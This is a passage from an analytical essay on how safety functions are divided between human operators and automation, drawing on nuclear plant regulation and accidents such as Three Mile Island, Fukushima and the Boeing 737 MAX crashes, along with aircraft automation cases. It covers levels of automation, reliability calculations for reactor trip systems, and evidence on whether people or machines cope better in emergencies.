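Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception. The response to the clogged strainer at Duane Arnold was at level 1 because the computer suggested nothing. The automatic alarm does not count, since the scale covers decisions and actions.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by applying a scale of levels separately to each of the four stages introduced earlier: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system then has a level for each stage instead of a single level overall, and the description now covers the strainer alarm.

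They also proposed a way to choose the profile. A designer picks a trial level for each stage and first considers its effects on the people involved, including whether it would lower their workload or just shift it, whether they would still understand what was happening, and whether they would trust the machine too readily or lose the skill to work without it. If the level passes, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. The designer then adjusts the level and repeats the evaluation.

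Parasuraman and his colleagues accepted high automation for gathering and analysing information if it was reliable. They were more cautious about automating the choice of action where a wrong choice could be disastrous, because no automation is perfectly reliable and the person may have stopped thinking about the problem. They made an exception for situations that leave a person no time to respond. Reactor shutdown fits that exception, and so do the responses to fast faults that ONR wants automated.

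ONR gives inspectors its own seven-step scale as an example. The scale includes arrangements that matter in a plant but don't appear in the ten levels, such as operating a valve locally by hand or operating equipment remotely while a computer limits the operator's inputs. It also separates automation that reports when it starts and finishes from automation that operators may not know is running. ONR warns against using the second kind.

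### What the NRC staff review found

NRC staff reviewed whether research since 1983 had produced anything better than the methods behind the agency's guidance, and published their answer on 31 December 2025 in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*. Their database search returned 8,729 unique records. They cut these to 2,088 by reading titles, to 638 by reading abstracts, and to 164 after a first look at the full texts. They also checked the reference lists of the papers they had found, which added 44 sources. The final set contained 123 sources.

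About 39 per cent of these sources used qualitative methods, which describe possible allocations without measuring them. Another 24 per cent used quantitative methods, often with simulations and measures of human performance, and 27 per cent mixed the two. The remaining 10 per cent fitted none of these. Quantitative methods were not significantly newer than qualitative ones. The reviewers concluded that all three approaches can work, but qualitative methods offer no clear way to include a physical process that performs a safety function without anyone making a decision.

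Few of the sources mentioned the 1951 Fitts list, but many followed its logic. Nearly all the papers on keeping people in the loop held that a person should keep the authority to decide, especially when the risks are high. The reviewers attributed this consensus to the limits of current machines, which they thought could not yet exercise judgement and expertise. If that is the reason, the consensus depends on the state of technology, just as the Fitts list did.

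Most of the sources that favoured shifting tasks during operation wanted the operator to trigger the shift, to avoid surprises. They disagreed about what should prompt the shift when the system triggers it, an arrangement known as adaptive automation. Their unanimous preference for shifting tasks is weaker support for sharing control than it may seem, because the reviewers recorded what each source advocated and did not combine the measured effects. The reviewers' count therefore measures how widely researchers hold the view, not how much safer shifting tasks makes a plant.

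Their search also had gaps. To keep the work manageable, they discarded the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 records, and gave "function allocation" and "levels of automation" as examples of topics that large. They relied on the reference lists to recover what this missed. The review covers only work in English, and Dickerson's presentation of it lists opinion papers, medical research and studies mainly about trust among the exclusions.

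The article also excludes research on driving, on the grounds that drivers' tasks are too different from controlling a nuclear plant, although Dickerson's slides list driving among the fields the review would include. The exclusion is reasonable for a regulator that wants methods for control rooms. But many experiments on sudden handover put people in driving simulators, so the review offers less on premise 4 than its size suggests.

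### A burst steam generator tube

The table sets out the NRC reviewers' example of a burst steam generator tube action by action, with the alternatives they mention.

| Action | Who or what performs it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the reactor | Automation | The operator, if automation fails |
| Stop main feedwater to the damaged generator | Operator, following a procedure | Automation |
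| Close the damaged generator's main steam isolation valve | Operator, following a procedure | Automation |
| Close its steam line drains and blowdown valves | Operator, following a procedure | Automation |
| Redirect auxiliary feedwater to the other generators | Operator, using motor-driven or turbine-driven pumps | Automation |
| Carry heat away from the fuel | Natural circulation | None given |
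| Monitor the natural circulation | Operator or automation | |

Shutdown is easy to allocate because it has to be fast and reliable. The four actions that isolate the generator are what the IAEA group calls hard manual tasks, since a procedure dictates them, and the NRC reviewers suggest that automation could take them over while the operator concentrates on decisions. The earlier step of working out which generator has the burst tube is harder to allocate, because isolating the wrong one would take away a working route for removing heat. A designer could therefore use level 5, in which the computer identifies the damaged generator, the operator checks and approves, and the computer closes the valves.

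Natural circulation depends on a function that the table assigns to an operator, because heat leaves the plant only if the intact generators keep receiving water.

The table also ends before the leak has stopped. Water escapes through the burst tube as long as the reactor's pressure is higher than the generator's, so operators have to cool the reactor and lower its pressure. Automatic water injection, which started because the pressure fell, was correct in the first minutes, but it now keeps the pressure up and would prolong the leak if it continued. Operators have to stop it at the right moment. ONR asks inspectors to check for this, since an allocation that suits one plant state may not suit the next.

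The relief valve at Ginna stuck open while the crew was using it to lower the pressure, and they then closed a second valve in the same line. None of the actions in the table covers that step, although every plant of this type prepares for the original event.

### Events outside the analysed list

The British guide includes accidents beyond the design basis in function allocation, but only those the plant's safety analysis describes. The comparison below shows how much of the procedure still works for an event that no one has described.

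| Step | Event on the list | Event outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the functions | Analysts derive them from the accident | Broad safety functions still apply, but detailed tasks may be missing |
| Is automation mandatory? | The time available, legal requirements and human limits usually settle it | Settled only for automation that responds to plant readings, whatever the cause |
| Is automation feasible? | Engineers can write a specification and test it | Nobody can specify a response made for this event |
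| Who does the rest? | Designers compare expected performance and use judgement | Judgement, with no performance data for the event |
| Is the human job workable? | Designers can test it in a simulator | There is no scenario to run |

The second row is useful because an allocation made for a function can cover events that its designers never considered. Automatic shutdown at North Anna, for example, worked in an earthquake stronger than the design assumed. The IAEA group similarly recommended defining safety goals and functions for the whole plant, so that designers can derive operators' tasks and procedures without analysing every combination of faults.

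Assigning urgent actions to automation fails when the automation does not identify the situation correctly. At Byron, the protective relays did not detect the faulty power supply, and the crew disconnected it after about eight minutes, well within the 30 minutes in which ONR would expect automatic action. The crew had to take over at short notice, which the IAEA group had hoped to avoid. They did so because the automation had failed, not because a comparison had shown that people would do the job better.

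The methods leave unforeseen events to people for much the same reason. The IAEA group wrote that functions in extreme accidents "must inevitably be left with the human", partly because people are flexible and partly because automation is difficult or impossible to specify for unexpected tasks. But the group also lists severe consequences and mistakes that people can't correct as warning signs that people should not do a task, and both are likely in an extreme accident. Its procedure has no step for weighing these dangers against the lack of a specification for automation, so the functions go to people regardless. Nobody can check whether a person could do the resulting job until someone can describe the event.

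## Is automation more reliable in emergencies that were foreseen?

Premise 2, that automation is more reliable than people in foreseen emergencies, is easier to test than the other three because engineers can describe these emergencies, rehearse them in a simulator and count how often the equipment for them fails in tests. The evidence for it is strongest when the response must be fast and simple.

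### The minutes in which operators don't count

If the largest coolant pipe in a pressurised-water reactor breaks, most of the water escapes within about half a minute. Control rods drop into the core within a few seconds of an automatic signal. In that time operators might notice that many alarms had come on, but they would hardly have begun to work out why.

Safety analysts allow for this by assuming that operators do nothing useful for a set time after an accident starts, called the grace period. After that, analysts may credit human actions, which means relying on them to show that the event is under control. If the plant needs operators to act sooner, designers have to automate the action or change the plant, for example by fitting a larger tank of cooling water.

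In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) set these times. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) explains that the times depend on how often engineers expect the event to happen.

| Expected frequency of the event | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one manipulation |
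|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 a year | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| From 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 a year | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 100 a year | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

The times come from measurements of crews in simulators in 1984. The measurements were pooled across several pressurised-water plants, and the times were set at the 95 per cent probability level, which should cover all but the slowest responses. Designers used the 1984 edition early in a project to choose between operator action and automatic protection, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*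 (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and documenting the time needed for manual actions.

Elsewhere the usual figure is 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) counts from when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed, while western European regulators jointly count from the initiating event. The IAEA gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of suitable minimums. Korean analysts also assume 30 minutes for many accidents.

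Suppose a plant needs a pump running within 50 minutes of the first indication, and starting it by hand takes 12 minutes. Under the British scheme, analysts assume that the crew begins at 30 minutes, or later if diagnosis is likely to take longer. A crew that begins at 30 minutes finishes at 42, with 8 minutes to spare. If diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the crew finishes at 52, so the designers can't rely on a manual start.

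ONR treats its 30-minute figure as a design principle, based on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from an analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for every event and plant.

Grace periods are therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than they seem, because a rule that gives operators no credit for acting in the first half hour doesn't show that they would have failed. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant design company, think the rule is too cautious for common events. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws water from the reactor's cooling circuit during normal operation. Korean analysts credited no operator action for the first 30 minutes, but the NRC allowed credit after 10 minutes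 for the American design on which the Korean plants were based.

### Voting among four channels

The case for automation is strongest for shutting down the reactor. Many reactor trip systems have four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics. A channel signals a trip when its reading crosses a limit, and the rods drop if at least two of the four channels signal one. A single faulty channel therefore can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

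Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to vote when it should. The system then fails only if at least three channels fail. There are four ways to pick which three fail while the other works, and one way for all four to fail, so if failures are independent the chance is

4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴ ≈ 0.000000004,

or about 4 in a billion demands.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of channel failures have a cause that disables all four channels together, such as a batch of badly made parts or a technician who sets every channel to the same wrong limit. This is a common-cause failure, and its chance is

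0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. That is about 12,500 times the chance of failure from independent faults, which now adds almost nothing to the total. Extra channels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the shared cause would disable them as well. Designers can reduce the shared fraction by measuring different quantities in different channels, buying equipment from different makers and putting it in separate rooms.

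The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a shared cause may disable only some of the channels. In July 2006 a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden sent a voltage surge into the plant. In a study for the Swedish regulator, *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation*, Lackman (2011) reports that the surge disabled several supposedly independent systems. The reactor shut down automatically, but two of the four diesel generators failed to start automatically, and operators lost the display of control rod positions.

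Voting also protects against unwanted action. If each channel had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly voting to trip, a single-channel system would have the same chance of shutting down needlessly. With two-out-of-four voting and independent faults, the chance would be about 6 in a million, because there are six possible pairs of channels and each pair has a 1 in a million chance of voting wrongly together.

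### Trip systems in service

Trip systems fail too rarely for analysts to estimate their reliability by counting failures of the whole system. Instead, analysts use tests and service records to estimate how often each part fails, then combine the estimates in a fault tree, a model of every combination of failures that would make the system fail.

NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998) covers plants by one US reactor maker from 1984 to 1998. Without operator help, the protection system's average chance of failure was 6.5 to 7.5 in a million demands, depending on the design, and common-cause failures contributed about 99 per cent of it. NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives 20 to 22 in a million for another maker's plants, with about 95 per cent from common causes in the main design.

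These systems differ in detail from the four-channel example, but the results are closer to its common-cause figure of 50 in a million than to 4 in a billion. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of at least 1,600.

Almost half of the Westinghouse figure came from a pair of circuit cards that pass on the command to trip. If both cards fail, the command doesn't get through, even if the sensor channels have voted correctly. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, but staff found the fault before restarting it.

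The automation's good record is partly due to the technicians who keep it working, so a comparison that credits the machine alone is incomplete. In the Combustion Engineering study, only two component failures were discovered when a plant needed to trip. Staff found most of the others during tests or routine inspection rounds.

Both studies also cover periods that begin just after the best-known failure. On 25 February 1983, an automatic trip signal reached the two trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey, but neither opened to cut power to the control rods. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed to respond to an automatic signal three days earlier, but a manual trip at almost the same moment had hidden the fault. The manual signal worked because it used a second mechanism in each breaker. Engineers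 later connected the automatic signal to that mechanism too.

### Comparing crews with machines

The NRC's early figures for human reliability were assumptions. In *Item B-17*, a 1982 analysis of whether to automate more emergency actions, staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful first period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic safety controls would fail once in 10,000.

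| What has to work | Failures per million demands | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four channels, independent failures only | 0.004 | Worked example |
| Four channels, 5 per cent shared failures | 50 | Worked example |
| Combustion Engineering trip systems | 6.5 to 7.5 | Model using service data |
| Westinghouse trip systems | 20 to 22 | Model using service data |
| Automatic safety controls in general | 100 | Assumption |
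| Trained operators, early in an emergency | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Trained operators, later | 1,000 | Assumption |

Trip systems would still be more reliable than crews even if these numbers were far off, but the gap narrows when crews have more time. In their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated the chance that a crew would fail to diagnose a single abnormal event at 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 minutes, 1 in 1,000 after 30 minutes and 1 in 10,000 after an hour. The last figure matches the NRC's assumption for automatic controls. These estimates rely heavily on expert judgement and leave out mistakes in carrying out the response, but they suggest that premise 2 applies mainly to urgent tasks.

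Even for reactor trip, the best arrangement uses both automation and people. When the analysts assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand once in 100 times, the estimated chance that the reactor would not trip fell by about 75 per cent at Westinghouse plants and by between 13 and 78 per cent at Combustion Engineering plants. A fully independent backup with a 1-in-100 failure rate would have cut it by 99 per cent, but the operator's button and the automatic system share some equipment, and neither can help if the rods are stuck.

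In the 1982 analysis, staff also assessed further automation, assuming it would take over half of the early actions still left to operators and a fifth of the later ones. They estimated that this would prevent about 4 core melts in every 10 million reactor-years, at a cost of $72 million across 143 plants, but stressed that the uncertainties were very large. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, because better training, simulators and rewritten emergency procedures had already dealt with the concern.

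### Three Mile Island

The standard example of people overriding automation that was working properly is the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open on top of the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. The tank normally holds water with steam above it, and operators control the pressure of the whole circuit by heating or cooling the steam.

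Water and steam escaped through the valve and the pressure fell. After two minutes, the low pressure triggered high-pressure injection, which pumped about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the circuit. Less than three minutes later, the operators had stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to below 100 gallons a minute.

They did this because they thought the reactor had too much water. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, which was rising. But the valve at the top of the pressuriser was open, so water surged up into it, and when water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, the steam pushed in still more. The pressuriser level could therefore be high even when the reactor was not full.

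Their training made this misreading more dangerous. Instructors had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure and might damage the circuit. They had learned to recognise a leak by pressure and level falling together. A panel light suggested that the relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the electrical command to close. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, normally a sign of a leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew was used to high readings.

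More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been a fairly minor incident if the operators had left the injection running.

Another crew had responded the same way eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same maker. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators had cut back injection because the pressuriser level was rising. That reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues argued that designers often overlook the operator's job of checking whether signals are valid.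 They noted that crews often act on false alarms and wrong data without checking them, and suggested automating the check.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that automation can be more reliable at starting a planned response than people are at leaving it running, but it is poor evidence for automation in general, because the relief valve that stuck open was also automatic. The injection system also had an easier job than the crew, since it only had to respond to low pressure, while the crew had to explain why pressure and water level were moving in opposite directions.

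Lackman recounts that after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl (1986), designers tended to automate more and to limit operators' power to stop automatic safety functions. Under ONR's current guidance, operators should not be able to disable a working safety system during the first 30 minutes while a protection signal still requires that system to run. They must be able to start safety systems early and to step in if one fails. Such a rule would probably have kept the injection running at Three Mile Island, because the pressure stayed below the level that triggers injection.

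But locking people out is risky if the automation is wrong. The IAEA group found that countries differed on how far operators could intervene in automatic protective sequences. Designers had often decided that manual controls were worth the added complexity because they let operators respond to further equipment failures. At the Swedish plant that Lackman visited, operators could intervene in the automatic isolation of the reactor only if certain sensor readings met set conditions, so the lockout depended on those sensors being accurate.

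### Automatic rescues in aircraft

In some fighter aircraft emergencies, automation acted and the pilot survived. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US F-16s uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it is, the system takes over at the last moment and pulls up, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Acting so late keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying.

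The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ because one page is older. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a case in which a trainee passed out from the forces of a turn and the system recovered the aircraft.

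*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Both figures come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of rescues leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. The rescues also do not show that automation flies better than an alert pilot. An unconscious pilot cannot pull up, so even fairly unreliable automation would be an improvement.

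Garmin's Autoland, which lands a small aircraft without a pilot, was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, according to the company (Sweeney and Ali, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, 2025). AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself, chose an airport near Denver, flew there, lowered the landing gear and braked to a stop on the runway. Garmin confirmed that the activation was neither a test nor a demonstration (AvBrief, *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*).

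The claim holds up, but both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. The aircraft's operator told AIN that they chose to leave Autoland on because they faced cloud, ice and mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They also couldn't keep some of Autoland's functions and do the rest themselves. They monitored it and were ready to take over.

Autoland nevertheless broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. It could not detect whether the pilots were conscious, and had engaged because cabin pressure was low. The controller assumed that the aircraft had no working radio and cleared it to land on any runway. The false message did no harm here, but Autoland flew the aircraft more reliably than it reported the emergency.

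A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed in 95 per cent of emergencies would still have a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding the first time. Autoland would need about 3,000 successful emergency landings in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Garmin can learn a good deal from test flights, but only to the extent that they resemble real emergencies.

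### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both aircraft systems responded to real dangers, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, automation responded to a danger that didn't exist. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air seemed too steep. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep angles. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

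On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines flight took off. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

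In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on the pilots to protect against such a fault, assuming they would recognise the tail's movement as a known type of malfunction and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption, Boeing didn't class the failure as catastrophic and could justify using one sensor. US accident investigators pointed out in 2019 that when Boeing's engineers tested the assumption in a simulator, they moved the tail but didn't reproduce the other effects of a failed sensor. In the accidents, the control column was also shaking and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. A congressional inquiry later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The Lion Air pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

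Four seconds is much shorter than the five minutes that ANSI/ANS-58.8 gave reactor crews to diagnose even a common event. The comparison is partly unfair, because pilots already have their hands on the controls. For the same reason, ONR accepts much faster responses from crane drivers, as long as the signal is clear, the action is simple and nothing else competes for their attention. The 737 MAX pilots were already at the controls, but they had no clear signal and many other things competed for their attention.

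Two-out-of-four voting would have ignored a single bad sensor. Boeing's redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than a small amount. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, so the pilots fly without MCAS, which they can do safely. Handling doubtful channels is simpler in a reactor trip system, because dropping the control rods is nearly always safe. Automation is much harder to make reliable when both acting and failing to act can kill people.

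Premise 2 therefore holds only to the extent that the specification is correct, the sensors are accurate and the channels are independent. MCAS carried out its instructions, but it acted on a false reading and had no second channel to check it against. The relays at Byron had accurate readings but followed a faulty specification. At Salem, two breakers had the same defect. All three automatic systems faced the kind of situation they were designed for, or appeared to from their sensors, so foreseeing an emergency doesn't guarantee that automation will handle it correctly.

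## Do people cope better with events nobody planned for?

Premise 3 is that people cope better than automation in beyond-design-basis events. The best evidence for it is a handful of rescues in which crews did things no designer had specified. But rescues don't show how often people succeed. In several of them the automation had also lost its power or its sensors, so those cases don't show that crews do better than working automation.

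### Skill, rules and knowledge

In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, divided operators' behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement that needs no conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a rule learned from experience, colleagues or a written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person has to set a goal, use a mental model of the system to predict the results of different plans, and choose one.

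Operators at Duane Arnold needed only a rule to start a standby pump when the running one tripped. The crew at Three Mile Island needed to reason from physics, but they applied the rule they had, which was never to let the pressuriser fill. Rasmussen cites testimony that two of them later gave to Congress to show how hard it is to stop looking for a rule. Edward Frederick said that the instruments suited the accidents designers had anticipated, and could lead operators to wrong conclusions in any other. Craig Faust said that the crew had been trying to find the right procedure among several, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

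Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, explain why reasoning from knowledge is poorly suited to urgent situations. Analysis goes one step at a time, strains working memory and produces more errors than recognising a pattern, which is fast and takes little effort. They describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which some people judged an object's size by eye and others calculated it. More of those who calculated got exactly the right answer, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely as the judgements by eye, which were seldom exact but never far off.

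Conventional automation works roughly at the level of rules, since it matches readings to conditions and carries out a stored response. People can also work one level above rules, which is the best theoretical reason to believe premise 3, but they are slowest and make their worst mistakes at that level. Early reviews at Risø of 29 serious nuclear events and 100 air accidents found that the errors behind them arose when operators met situations that designers had not anticipated.

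Experts often avoid analysis even in unusual events. Vicente and Rasmussen report interviews in which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied more than a hundred non-routine decisions by firefighters, soldiers and design engineers. The experts often recognised something familiar in the situation and acted on the first plausible plan. This saves time if the resemblance is real, which it wasn't at Three Mile Island.

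People also tend to overlook whatever a display leaves out. When researchers left some categories out of a diagram of possible faults, both novices and technical experts underestimated the missing ones. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore wanted displays to show the physical relationships that hold in a healthy plant, so that any fault would show up as a broken relationship. If 50 kilograms of water a second flow into a tank and 50 flow out, but the amount in the tank falls by 5 kilograms a second, there must be a leak, even if nobody has imagined how it could happen. A computer can do the same subtraction, though, so noticing a new fault this way doesn't require a person.

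### Two plants and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Seven reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, two plants about 12 kilometres apart, both owned by TEPCO. All seven shut down automatically. A tsunami reached both plants within the hour. A government committee, a parliamentary commission, TEPCO and the IAEA each investigated, and they broadly agree on the conditions the two workforces faced.

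| | Daiichi, Units 1 to 4 | Daini, Units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors running before the earthquake | 3 | 4 |
| Tsunami height TEPCO had allowed for | About 6 m | About 5 m |
| Estimated height of the tsunami | About 13 m | About 9 m |
| Ground level at the reactor buildings | 10 m | 12 m |
| Outside power afterwards | None | One line |
| Batteries and control room instruments | Lost at Units 1, 2 and 4, but Unit 3 kept its batteries for over a day | Mostly working |
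| Seawater pumps for removing heat | All lost | One set left, at Unit 3 |
| Outcome | Three cores melted | All four reactors safely cold by 15 March |

The tsunami was a beyond-design-basis event at both plants, larger than either was built to withstand. Operators at Daini could still monitor their reactors and pump water into them, but three of the four reactors had lost the means of transferring heat to the sea. About 200 workers hauled roughly 9 kilometres of heavy power cable across the site by hand in a little over a day, and replacement pump motors arrived by air and road. The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, changed the order of work when the pressure in Unit 1 began to rise faster than in Unit 2. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by the morning of 15 March.

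Workers at Daiichi improvised too, with much less to work with. They powered instruments with batteries from cars and buses, and wired ten of them together to get the 120 volts a relief valve needed. They laid cable to a generator truck and pumped water into the reactors with fire engines. Several of these efforts failed for reasons outside the workers' control. One group finished connecting a truck to Unit 2's electrical system minutes before the hydrogen explosion at Unit 1, which wrecked the cable.

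### The isolation condenser at Unit 1

The most damaging misjudgement concerned Unit 1's isolation condenser, which should have kept the reactor cool without any pumps. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses and runs back down. The condenser had started automatically after the earthquake. The operators then switched it on and off by hand because it was cooling the reactor faster than their procedures allowed, and it was off when the tsunami arrived.

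Its valves also had a protective circuit that closed them if a pipe burst. Engineers had designed the circuit to treat a loss of its own power as a burst, which is the cautious choice in an ordinary fault. When the water flooded the batteries, the circuit probably signaled the valves to close. So a human action and an automatic one, each reasonable in the emergencies the designers had in mind, both helped to cut off the cooling.

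The operators couldn't tell which valves were open because the panel was dark. Nobody on the shift had seen the condenser run before that afternoon. Someone checked its outlet on the side of the reactor building and saw a little steam, which the site's emergency centre took as a sign that the condenser was working. At about 17:15, engineers there calculated from a brief reading of the water level that the fuel would be uncovered within an hour. They should have inferred from this that the condenser had stopped, but nobody did.

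Some indicator lights came back at 18:18 and showed closed valves. The operators opened them, saw steam for a short time, and closed one again at 18:25 because they feared that the condenser's tank had run dry. The emergency centre didn't realise they had closed it, and its staff still believed that Unit 1 had cooling until shortly before midnight, when a reading showed very high pressure in the containment. TEPCO later calculated that core damage had begun at around 19:00.

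A correct diagnosis in the late afternoon might not have saved the core. The fire engines could not push water in against the reactor's full pressure, and the relief valves that could lower it needed electricity. Some of the condenser's valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them. But the government committee concluded that the mistake delayed injecting water and releasing pressure, and the explosion that followed at Unit 1 made the work at the other reactors harder.

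### People or surviving equipment?

Surviving equipment probably accounts for most of the difference between the two plants. Daini's workers had a live power line to connect their cables to, and instruments that showed which reactor needed help first. Units 5 and 6 at Daiichi support this explanation. They stood on slightly higher ground, and one air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 survived. Operators used it to power both units and bring them to cold shutdown. The comparison isn't perfect, since both units had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake and were producing much less heat than the reactors that had been running.

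The government committee did find differences in how operators at the two plants acted. At Daini, operators made sure that a replacement water source would work before they gave up the one they were using. At Daiichi's Unit 3, early on 13 March, operators stopped a steam-driven injection pump that they thought was about to break, intending to switch to a low-pressure fire pump. They then couldn't open the relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure. It rose beyond what the fire pump could overcome, and Unit 3 received no water for almost seven hours.

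Even in this case, it is hard to judge whether people or automation coped better. TEPCO later calculated that the steam-driven pump had probably stopped delivering enough water several hours before anyone switched it off. It also concluded that the reactor's automatic depressurisation system had probably opened the relief valves that morning, just before the workers could do it with their car batteries. The system had apparently responded to a misleading pressure signal, so an automatic action that nobody expected made it possible for the fire engines to pump water into the reactor.

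Fukushima suggests that *s*, the crew's success rate in the earlier calculation, depends heavily on the equipment left to them. Two workforces from the same company, with similar training, had very different results in the same tsunami. Relying on people to handle unplanned events therefore also requires planning what equipment they will have. Regulators acknowledged this when they made plants buy portable pumps and generators.

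Most of the automatic safety systems at Fukushima Units 1 and 2 had no electricity, so the accident also shouldn't be treated as a case of people outperforming automation. People could act because they don't run on the plant's power supply, an advantage that has little to do with creativity.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed away from Singapore. A badly made oil pipe had cracked, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The leaking oil caught fire and a turbine disc broke free of its shaft, sped up and flew apart. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that pieces of the disc tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring in the wing.

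The A380 has a system that detects faults, ranks them and displays a checklist for each. David Evans, one of the pilots, later recalled 43 messages in the first minute and about ten more after that. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through the checklists. Each checklist dealt with a fault that engineers had foreseen, such as low hydraulic pressure or fuel out of balance between the wings, but none covered so many faults at once.

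The crew followed most of the checklists but questioned what each would do to this aircraft. One called for moving fuel to balance the wings, but the pilots decided against it because the fuel might have gone through broken pipes or into a leaking tank. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, has described giving up on the growing list of failures and asking instead what still worked, as if he were building a simple aircraft from the parts he had left.

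The crew also gathered information that the aircraft's sensors couldn't supply. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing, and a passenger who was also a pilot pointed out a fluid leak on the tail camera picture. When the landing-distance program gave no answer, the crew rechecked their entries and removed the assumption of a wet runway. The program then calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare on a 4,000-metre runway. They tested how the aircraft handled and landed safely. Because fuel was leaking near hot brakes and one engine would not shut down, they kept the passengers on board until it was safe to leave by stairs.

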